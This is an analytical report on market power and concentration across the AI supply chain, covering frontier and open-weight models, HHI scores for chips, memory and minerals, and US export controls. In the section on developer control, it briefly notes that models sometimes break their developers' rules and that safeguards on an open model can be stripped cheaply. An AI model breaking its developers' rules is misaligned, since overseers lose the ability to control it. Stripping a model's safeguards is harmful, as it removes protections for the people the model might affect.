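A developer that rents all its computers can still have power over its customers if they can get what they need only from its model. That model would be a chokepoint, like ASML's machines. But if several models do a job equally well, they are a commodity, and customers can buy whichever is cheapest. In late 2026 the best models are scarce, while models a few months behind them are plentiful and often free. Developers' power therefore depends largely on how much extra customers will pay for the best models.

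### Why only a few developers might survive

A developer pays to train a model once, and each answer afterwards costs little. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that this favours large firms. A developer with twice as many customers needs to recover only half as much of the training cost from each (economies of scale). The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so the developer can spread the cost over many industries (economies of scope).

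Rising training costs also reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading models roughly tripled each year. If customers pay developers $100 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to keep up, ten developers can break even. If the cost of keeping up then triples every year while the $100 billion only doubles, the market can support six developers after one year, four after two and two after three. Korinek and Vipra do not predict this outcome, because the market might grow as fast as the costs.

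Few people know how to build leading models, and learning takes years. Those who can prefer employers with plenty of compute and skilled colleagues, so a newcomer usually has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Universities are losing the people who would teach these skills to others. The share of AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

A leader's users may also strengthen its position, because their conversations provide training data that improves the model and attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this feedback and finds that the market can tip into monopoly if the feedback is strong enough. Korinek and Vipra doubt that it is very strong in practice, since user data is not the main source of better models. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* also points out that a developer learns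 little from customers who keep full control of their data. Habit may protect a leader more than this feedback does, because many users never try a competitor.

The market became more competitive while Korinek and Vipra were writing. In their first draft, from September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had 69% of the market at the end of that year. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from the top-ranked and fourth-ranked models would have preferred the top-ranked model's only about 58% of the time, and prices barely covered running costs.

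Fierce competition can still lead to concentration later. If prices cover only running costs, nobody recovers the cost of training, and developers drop out until the survivors can charge more. Many internet platforms went through years of losses before a few came to dominate. But those platforms also had network effects, meaning that each new member made them more useful to the others, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins.

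App-store data up to the end of 2025 do not show the market tipping toward a single assistant. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* tracked seven AI assistants and found that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that they took users from competitors. ChatGPT had by far the largest share. The lack of evidence for switching is encouraging for smaller developers while the market is growing, but it is also consistent with ChatGPT's users staying out of habit.

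### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so its quality limits what other developers can charge. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

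Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding how much earlier a closed model reached an open model's score. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Five months earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5. Three days after Kimi's release, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2.

When the best models are improving quickly, an open model can therefore be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found the same on another index in June. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 51, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60.

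Some tests give longer lags. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

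*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, its four-month gap would become nearly eight months. Some of the extra gap may arise because outside companies run the open models badly during private tests.

The lag is not clearly shrinking either. It was about three months on Epoch AI's index in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has widened slightly since then.

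The lag limits how long a developer can charge extra for being ahead. If a model costs $6 billion to train and earns a premium only until a free model matches it, the developer needs to earn $1.5 billion a month above running costs to recover the training cost with a four-month lead, or $750 million a month with an eight-month lead.

Following also takes much less computing than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. The model came within two points of GPT-5, which was five months older and took about 11 times as much computing. Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, and neither estimate includes experiments, but the difference is large enough that a sizeable error would not erase it.

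Followers can save money by reusing published methods or by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. American investigators have found that major Chinese developers did this through fraudulent accounts with American companies. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, American developers could lengthen the lag by detecting such accounts or by not releasing their best models.

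### Chinese models in American companies

Open models can be far cheaper to use. According to *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026), a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on selected benchmarks at $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Claude. If the two were fully interchangeable, few customers would pay 30 times as much for Claude. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth suggests that many customers find differences the benchmarks don't measure, or that they are slow to switch.

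Some large companies have switched at least part of their work to Chinese open-weight models. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee spent seven months examining Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairs concluded in November that American companies increasingly choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

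Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures don't include this use.

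The chairs compare this with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is partly right, because replacing a model can take time. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one that it had built into a larger system. But it said it could switch away from most of the others, and it has tried models from at least six Chinese developers, so no single developer has much control over it.

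Alibaba also cannot switch off a copy of Qwen that Airbnb already has. The companies depend on Chinese developers mainly for the next version, and that supply is less certain. The House committee found that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses while state funds and subsidised compute support them. Some new licences require big business users to make a separate agreement with the developer. China's government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Epoch AI already lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's servers.

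If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best weights, the copies in circulation would keep working but fall further behind every month. American developers could then charge more, unless someone else paid to train free models. The two chairs want a national effort to train them. They say American developers do not yet offer an open model with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility as the Chinese ones.

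### Gahntz's four scenarios

In *Who Wins AI?* (2026), Maximilian Gahntz, a policy adviser and Mozilla fellow, describes four scenarios for the future market, based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. The last column of the table lists observations that would fit each scenario.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Who benefits most | Signs to look for |
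|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers of applications and companies that already reach many users | New developers match the leaders without a very rich backer |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure | Prices converge, but only a few giants can train leading models |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Low | Companies with valuable data from their own industry | Different developers lead in different fields, and general models do not catch up |
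| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers | Leading models keep their high prices, and open models fall further behind |

According to Gahntz, only Big AI would justify the very high valuations of frontier developers. Application makers do best when models are cheap and interchangeable, but a large technology company that enters their market can still drive them out of it.

Gahntz also concludes that chip and compute providers win in all four scenarios. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) similarly argues that infrastructure companies earn revenue whichever model succeeds. Gahntz's conclusion is least certain in the Generic AI scenario, where training and running models becomes much cheaper. Compute providers would then gain only if people used AI so much more that total demand still rose. Use has grown that much so far. Epoch AI's newsletter described demand for tokens growing about tenfold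 a year, while the capacity to produce them grew three- to fourfold. If capacity caught up, owners of compute would lose much of their power to charge high prices.

In 2026, the market for frontier models looks most like the Big AI scenario. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest $745 billion this year, and few companies can pay for infrastructure on that scale. The market for models a few months behind the frontier looks more like the Generic AI scenario, with many similar models at very low prices.

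Which of these two markets grows faster depends on whether better models eventually stop helping customers. A company gains little from upgrading a support assistant that already answers nearly every question correctly, but a company searching for new drugs or software flaws may always want the best model available. If most work is like the support assistant's, developers will have to recover training costs from a small group of demanding customers.

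The most useful thing to track would be how the price of a leading model changes once an open model matches it. A quick fall would suggest one of the two commodity scenarios. The number of developers still training leading models would then help show which one, since many could survive in Generic AI but only a few in Brent Crude AI.

### Models that speed up AI research

A developer could gain a much larger lead by using its best model to build the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest competitor, and better AI tools let it work 50% faster. After a year it has made as much progress as its competitor would make in 18 months, so its lead has grown from four months to ten. If the loop continued, one developer could eventually dominate the market. The loop would stop if the difficulty of finding further improvements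 grew faster than the tools improved.

Competitors can also do research with any model they can buy or download, so the leader's advantage comes only from the difference between its private model and those that everyone can use. Keeping its best model for internal use would increase that difference and prevent distillation. But the leader would give up sales, which is hard for a company with large compute bills.

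The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the AI agents used in the company's own research completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

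Agents are clearly improving fast, but these percentages do not measure how much faster OpenAI's research has become. Suppose all research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and the tasks that agents finished took no human time. People would still have to do 54% of the work, so the same staff could do about 1.85 times as much (1 / 0.54). The same calculation for March gives 1.3 times. The real effect could be smaller, because people must choose tasks and check results, or larger, because agents also help with tasks they cannot finish alone.

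The mix of tasks may have changed as well. Researchers learn which tasks agents do well, and handing over more of those would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. Giving them harder tasks would lower it. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents were taking on increasingly complex work, so the figures may understate how much the agents improved.

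In the same instalment, OpenAI cautioned that AI research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measurements. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, but Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover.

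None of the figures compare OpenAI with its competitors. If Anthropic and Google get similar help from their own agents, all three move faster and none pulls ahead. They could still leave smaller developers behind, because heavy use of agents is expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top users run up bills of $23,000 a day. Running the experiments that agents propose also takes chips.

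OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, a developer with enough compute could make up for a shortage of skilled people by running more copies of the system. Scarce talent would then be less of a barrier to competitors, and scarce chips more of one. The open-weight lag has widened since 2025, but too little to show that a feedback loop has started. A lag that grew steadily for a year or more, while open developers kept adding compute, would be much better evidence.

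### Who decides what a model does

Developers have more power to direct AI than chipmakers or cloud companies do, because they shape a model's behaviour before anyone else uses it. The House committee says a company that adopts a model also takes on "the influence of those who developed and trained it". Training is imprecise, and models sometimes break their developers' rules. But customers can usually tell less than developers about what training has done, since ordinary tests can miss differences in how models behave.

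Developers also set rules for the models they sell. Because a closed model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, the developer can refuse requests, change the model's instructions or close a customer's account. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over such rules.

Developers gain further influence over other companies by deciding who gets access to their models. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. They suggest that regulators could borrow from public utility law and require developers to treat similar customers alike. Developers can also keep a model from the public, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release.

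Releasing the weights ends most of this control. The developer can no longer see how people use the model, update their copies or cut them off. A licence can still set conditions. Meta's Llama licence, for example, excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users. But a licence restrains a large company that fears a lawsuit far more than it restrains an anonymous user.

Users can also change an open model's behaviour. The House committee reports that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in compute. An attacker who breached several large banks in South Korea in autumn 2026 reportedly used an open-source tool running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

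Some of the developer's influence survives in the weights. A company that fine-tunes Qwen for customer support changes how the model answers customers, but may leave its other behavior unchanged because the company has no reason to examine it. Companies also rename adapted models and build them into other products, so the final user may not know who trained the original. The developer can't adjust this remaining influence, and whoever runs the copy can override any part of it they notice.

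Open models also weaken the control that developers have when they never release their weights. Five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, an American developer found that Zhipu's open model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. Anthropic could still decide who used its own model, but people could get a comparable ability from Zhipu's.

The largest open models need many accelerators, so cloud companies can restrict a particular customer's access by refusing to run them. This restriction does not last long. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

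## Measuring concentration across the layers

AI companies can choose among dozens of language models and three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only one company makes EUV machines. Counting suppliers ignores their size, and a layer with ten suppliers is close to a monopoly if one of them makes 95% of the sales. Economists therefore use an index that gives large suppliers extra weight. Two studies from 2026 applied it to AI, but their methods differ so much that their numbers can't be compared directly.

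### How the index works

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero.

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK Hynix 57% of the HBM market in the last quarter of 2025, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. The index is therefore

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

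SK Hynix had 57% of the market but accounts for 78% of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives 2.4, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index value.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* describes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667. Under the department's *Guideline 1*, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a merger of Samsung and Micron would have added 924 points (2 × 22 × 21). The 1,800 threshold is a matter of judgement; American authorities introduced it in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and restored it in 2023.

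Scores can change quickly. The HBM index fell from about 4,760 in the second quarter of 2025 to 3,910 a year later, as Samsung's share rose from 15% to 33%. The index also doesn't depend on which company leads. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. If Micron kept its 18% share, the index would be about 3,700, only slightly lower than before.

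Even with three suppliers, market shares are uncertain. Bernstein's growth rates imply that SK Hynix was about 5% ahead of Samsung in the second quarter, while Counterpoint's share estimates put it about 50% ahead.

### Scores from models to gallium

Akimitsu collected or calculated the HHI for several steps in the AI supply chain, using the latest figures available in July 2026:

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
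|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| Chip design tools | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, while public debate and competition authorities focus on the model and cloud companies downstream. Competition law would be of little use upstream, because an American merger review cannot create a second maker of EUV machines or break up a Chinese industry.

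The highest concentration scores are more reliable than the lowest. Gallium's score comes from official statistics, and lithography's follows from ASML being the only supplier. Akimitsu labels the cloud figure a proxy because it uses revenue in place of installed computing capacity, and also labels the model usage figure a proxy.

When a source reports small suppliers only as a combined total, Akimitsu does not square that total, so the scores are minimums. Packaging's score of 8,100 is the square of one company's 90% share. The other 10% could add at most 100 points, if a single company had all of it.

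### Ore and refineries

For minerals, Akimitsu compares the countries that have the ore with those that mine and refine it. Reserves are the part of a deposit that miners could extract profitably at current prices, so reserves grow when prices rise.

| Mineral | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining or processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
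| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

For all four minerals, reserves are the least concentrated stage and refining is the most concentrated. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either. Akimitsu infers that investment created most of this concentration.

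The options for reducing concentration differ between minerals. Cobalt ore is concentrated in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has half of the reserves and mines 73% of the world's output. Manufacturers can make graphite from petroleum coke, but China already produces 91% to 94% of the synthetic graphite used in batteries, so switching to it would increase their dependence on China. For rare-earth processing, Akimitsu sees stockpiles as the main protection in the short run, because new plants take years to build and the available substitutes are poor. Magnets made without rare earths are about a tenth as strong.

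### Does concentration rise upstream?

These mineral scores fit poorly with the claim that concentration rises upstream. Refineries are downstream of mines, so within each mineral's supply chain, concentration rises downstream. Copper mining is as far upstream as anything Akimitsu measures, but its score of 1,206 is close to that of model usage.

The chip layers don't follow the pattern neatly either. Packaging is downstream of memory, since packaging firms take in finished memory, but its score is almost twice as high. Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, which are among the last products in the chip supply chain, but reports that one firm supplies 86% of them. That share alone would contribute 86² = 7,396 to the index. Further upstream, five firms supply 90% of silicon wafers, and if they were equal in size, the index would be only about 1,620.

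Concentration is low at both ends of the supply chain and highest in the middle. Lithography, packaging, accelerator design and mineral refining all require specialised equipment or experience that newcomers take years to acquire.

Akimitsu also switches units, measuring concentration by company from models to lithography but by country for gallium. If ten equal Chinese companies produced China's 99% of gallium, a company-level index would be about 980, lower than for model usage. The country-level score is still the right one for judging an export ban, since a ban applies to every producer in the country. But it does not show whether gallium producers can set a high price, because ten competing companies might undercut each other.

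Measuring every layer by country gives a fairer comparison. HBM scores 79² + 21² = 6,682 by supplier nationality, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean and Micron is American. The scores for packaging and lithography stay the same, because TSMC's whole share belongs to Taiwan and ASML's to the Netherlands. Models score about 4,000. The scores still rise from models to lithography, but much less steeply than in the first table.

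Akimitsu reports that the country score for models rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July. If each model belongs to one country, the only split that gives 5,539 is 16, 6 and 1. Moving two models from the first country to the second would lower the score to about 4,930. The 2025 data are much more reliable because they cover 164 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of them (48%) and American ones 68 (41%). Those shares give a score of about 4,040, and the remaining 17 models could add at most about 110 points.

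### How crowded is the market for models?

The score of 1,150 for models is based on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably spread their use more widely than most people do. The data also excludes use of the ChatGPT app. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, which is probably far above their share of worldwide customer spending on AI.

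Market shares from other sources can give a very different result. OpenAI and Microsoft together held 69% of the market at the end of 2023. Their shares would have contributed at least 2 × 34.5² = 2,380 points, the total for an equal split. Competition has increased since then, so this is not an estimate for 2026.

Akimitsu also gives an index of about 490 for 2025, based on the number of frontier models each developer released. This counts a model that hardly anyone uses the same as one with hundreds of millions of users. The sample also uses "frontier" broadly, since only a handful of companies could match the best models that year. Both scores therefore describe the crowded market for good models more than the much smaller market for the best ones. If four developers had equal shares of that smaller market, its index would be 2,500.

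### Drawing the boundary of a market

Economists disagree about whether American markets have become more concentrated, partly because they define those markets differently. Akimitsu cites one study that found rising concentration in national product markets between 1990 and 2014 but falling concentration in local ones. Another found that the typical narrowly defined product market became less concentrated between 1994 and 2019.

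Akimitsu defends narrow boundaries for AI inputs by arguing that a buyer who needs an EUV machine cannot use anything else. That is reasonable for lithography, but the cloud figure covers all cloud services, including those unrelated to AI. Akimitsu accepts that this makes the cloud score too low. A low cloud score overstates the rise in concentration towards the upstream layers, although Akimitsu says the rise is understated. The error may be small. If five hyperscalers own 71% of AI compute and Google has a quarter of the total, the index would be at least about 1,150, so the cloud figure of 1,410 is plausible.

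Electricity, which Huang puts at the bottom of the stack, has no concentration score. Akimitsu instead describes the wait for a grid connection, because the main obstacle is a queue that no single company's market share explains. Any index would depend heavily on how the market is defined. Many companies generate power across the United States, but a data centre usually has to get its grid connection from one local utility. A national index of generators would therefore be low, while an index of local connections would often be 10,000.

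### A map of organisations

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, published in November 2026, counts links between organisations instead of comparing the sales of suppliers within each layer. Its researchers built the map with an automated process:

1. They start with 36 organisations, mostly model providers, such as OpenAI, Alibaba and the French developer Mistral.
2. For each organisation and each month since November 2022, a program searches Google for its name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "acquisition". Additional searches cover three news sites.
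3. A language model reads each page twice and records which organisations have a relationship, what kind it is and which one supplies the other.
4. The researchers merge different names for the same organisation and remove those with fewer than three records. If several pages report the same kind of link between the same two organisations in one month, they count it once.

The resulting map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 records by hand and confirmed 45. They could not check four because the sources were unavailable, and one listed an established deal as only proposed. The recorded links therefore seem reliable, but the check does not measure how many links are missing.

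The researchers measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) on a scale from 0 to 1, treating each company's share of the links as its market share. Compute and hardware are the most concentrated at 0.054, followed by models at 0.036 and data at 0.026. Layers made up of about 18, 28 and 38 companies with equal shares would have the same scores.

These numbers do not measure market power. Each link counts for the organisations at both ends, so a sole supplier with 100 customers would have only half of the total and would score about 0.25. The researchers say revenue shares would probably show higher concentration.

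Repeated news coverage also adds links. Microsoft and OpenAI have a link for investment in 48 months, for partnership in 47 and for the supply of goods or services in 39, so their relationship counts at least 134 times. A contract that the press reports only once adds one link, however important it is.

The choice of the first 36 organisations also affects the results. The 15 best-connected organisations were all on that list or owned one that was. Snowflake, a data company on the list, is among the 15, while TSMC, which was not on it, is missing. The starting list may also explain part of the difference between hardware and models, because the researchers searched by name for many model developers but few chip companies.

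The researchers also conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures give conflicting results. The number of equal companies implied by the HHI has gone up, which means concentration has fallen. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (all equal) towards 1 (one organisation has everything), has also gone up. Both can rise when many small organisations join. Suppose ten companies have ten links each, and then 90 newcomers arrive with one link each. The HHI falls from 0.10 to 0.03, while the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.43. Links are now distributed less equally, even though each of the original ten companies has a smaller share of them.

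The map is more useful for showing who supplies whom. The researchers ranked organisations using SpringRank, a method that places suppliers above their customers as consistently as it can, even when some links form a loop. TSMC ranked furthest upstream, with a score of 1.60. The US government as a whole had the lowest score, −0.79, followed by India, US federal agencies and the US military.

A company can rank high on this measure without having much power. GMI Cloud and IREN, which rent out AI computing, rank not far below TSMC, although customers could replace either of them far more easily. ASML supplies TSMC and should rank above it, but it is not in the top six, probably because searches that start from model developers seldom reach it. Governments rank low because they mostly buy AI, and this part of the analysis covers only the supply of goods and services. It leaves out regulation,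 so a government's ability to ban exports does not affect its rank.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies find more concentration in chips and computing hardware than in models. Because they use different data and methods, their agreement adds some support to this finding, although the starting list weakens the evidence from the map. Both also find that TSMC holds an important upstream position.

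The map's scores and Akimitsu's cannot be put in one table because they measure different things. Multiplying the map's 0.054 by 10,000 gives 540, less than half of Akimitsu's lowest figure in the first table, but this does not make the two comparable. The map also combines chips, memory and rented computing in one category, where Akimitsu has several. It has no category for minerals, so it cannot show whether minerals are more concentrated than chips.

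### What a better measure would include

Two minerals can have nearly the same concentration index but pose very different risks. Cobalt refining scores 6,241 and tungsten mining 6,242. Cobalt-free batteries had more than 55% of the electric-car market in 2025, up from about 10% in 2020, so many buyers can do without cobalt. Manufacturers can use substitutes to reduce the amount of tungsten they need, but they still need some.

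A better measure would therefore include the time buyers need to replace a supplier. The estimates available for several layers rank them differently from the HHI:

| Layer | HHI | What replacing the main supplier would take |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | about 1,150 | Four months or more for an open model to match the best closed one |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | At least two years to build and equip a new plant |
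| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | More capacity at firms that already do this work |
| Gallium production | 9,804 | New recovery equipment at existing refineries, and buyers willing to pay more |
| EUV lithography | 10,000 | Probably until the end of the decade or later |

Gallium and lithography have almost the same HHI, but a second source of gallium would be much easier to create.

Spare capacity also matters, as the wider DRAM market shows. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) gives Samsung 38% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%. These shares give an index of about 2,800, well below the figure for HBM alone. CXMT's share had also risen from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter. But the shortage more than quadrupled the average DRAM price in a year, and most of the large new plants will not open until 2028. Revenue from the ordinary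 DRAM in servers and PCs, which is less concentrated than HBM, rose by 500%, while HBM revenue only about doubled.

One way to include spare capacity is to test whether the other suppliers could meet demand if one of them stopped. Electricity market regulators already use such tests. Micron had 18% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026 and contributed only 324 of the index's 3,913 points. But if the other two manufacturers were already producing as much as they could, losing Micron would leave buyers about 18% short.

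Two buyers in the same market can be in very different positions, depending on their contracts. A cloud company with one of the long-term contracts that cap DRAM prices has some protection from the shortage, while a phone maker without one has to pay whatever the same three or four suppliers ask. A useful measure would include how much of each supplier's output is already promised, at what price and for how long. This information is the hardest to collect because companies rarely publish their contracts.

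## Governments: power over layers they do not own

The US government does not own Nvidia or TSMC, but since November 2026 a Malaysian company has needed its permission to buy their most powerful chips. This power comes from jurisdiction, the authority to make rules and punish those who break them. A few companies control several layers of the AI supply chain, so a government that can give those companies orders can affect buyers in countries it does not govern.

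### How the law reaches foreign companies

Territory is the simplest basis for control. China can stop a shipment of gallium at its border, whoever owns the refinery. A government can also tell companies headquartered in its country what to do abroad, so American law applies to Amazon's data centres in Brazil as well as those in Virginia.

American export law extends beyond the country's borders because it can cover foreign goods made with American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if the factory used American software or equipment to make it. If TSMC ignored the rule, it would risk losing tools it needs and its largest customer.

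The law can also depend on who owns the buyer. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports within the US Commerce Department, issued guidance on this point. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, explain that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company is elsewhere. A Chinese firm therefore cannot legally avoid the controls by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

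### Weaponised interdependence

The best-known account of this kind of power comes from two political scientists, Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that companies create it by accident:

1. Companies form networks when they exchange payments, data or supplies.
2. Newcomers tend to join through companies that already have many connections, because this is cheaper and gives them access to more partners. A few hubs end up handling most of the traffic.
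3. Most hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States, which led the relevant industries when the networks grew.
4. The governments of those countries can then use the hubs against others.

A government can order a hub to cut someone off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from whatever passes through the hub. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else.

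A government with a hub on its territory may be able to watch the traffic through it but not to cut other countries off. Banks around the world arrange transfers through a messaging service called SWIFT. The United States and its allies can watch this traffic and exclude a country from it, as long as they agree with each other. American authorities can also get information from internet companies, but in 2019 they had no legal institutions for cutting other countries off the internet.

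Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected such power to fade, arguing that networks have several hubs, that dependence is mutual, and that others fill in missing connections over time. Farrell and Newman reply that established networks resist change in the short to medium term. In AI, the disagreement is about how quickly China can build its own chip industry.

The chip supply chain fits the theory well, because most leading accelerators depend on TSMC's factories and on American technology. The United States also has institutions suited to using that dependence. Under a 2018 law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its export rules without first asking for public comment.

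Control over chips can be used to cut buyers off, but a chipmaker learns little about what its customers do with a chip after the sale. Chips therefore fit one of the two effects better than the other, although TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* calls compute almost a textbook case of both. Cloud companies can see how much computing each customer uses, and developers of closed models receive their users' questions. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever they store it. According to *Sovereign Compute*, Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that data stored in France would be kept from US authorities.

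### American controls on chips

| Date | Change in US rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need licences to sell advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | The controls cover more chips, more equipment and more countries |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up licensing for chips worldwide |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
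| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider sales of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China |
| November 2026 | Data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies need licences for their chips |

The 2023 package was meant to close loopholes in the first rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). The United States could not control every chipmaking tool by itself and, as with SWIFT, needed an ally's agreement for the strongest measure. The Dutch government has blocked sales of ASML's EUV machines to China since 2019, after American lobbying.

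In January 2026 the US government loosened the rules for older chips. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers each application to sell the Nvidia H200, AMD's MI325X or weaker chips to China. The seller has to meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.
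- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the seller must give BIS a list of remote users from China and several other countries.

The last condition combines the two effects that Farrell and Newman describe, because BIS can refuse chips and uses that power to find out who will use them. The condition on factory capacity could be hard to meet while TSMC is short of wafers.

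The new policy has not brought Nvidia much visible business, and the company's latest sales forecast still excludes China. An American licence removes only one obstacle, since the Chinese government can also discourage companies from buying foreign chips.

### The November 2026 rule on renting

Chinese companies could still rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule should stop them from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal a week earlier. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) says the scandal heightened concern about Chinese access through Southeast Asia.

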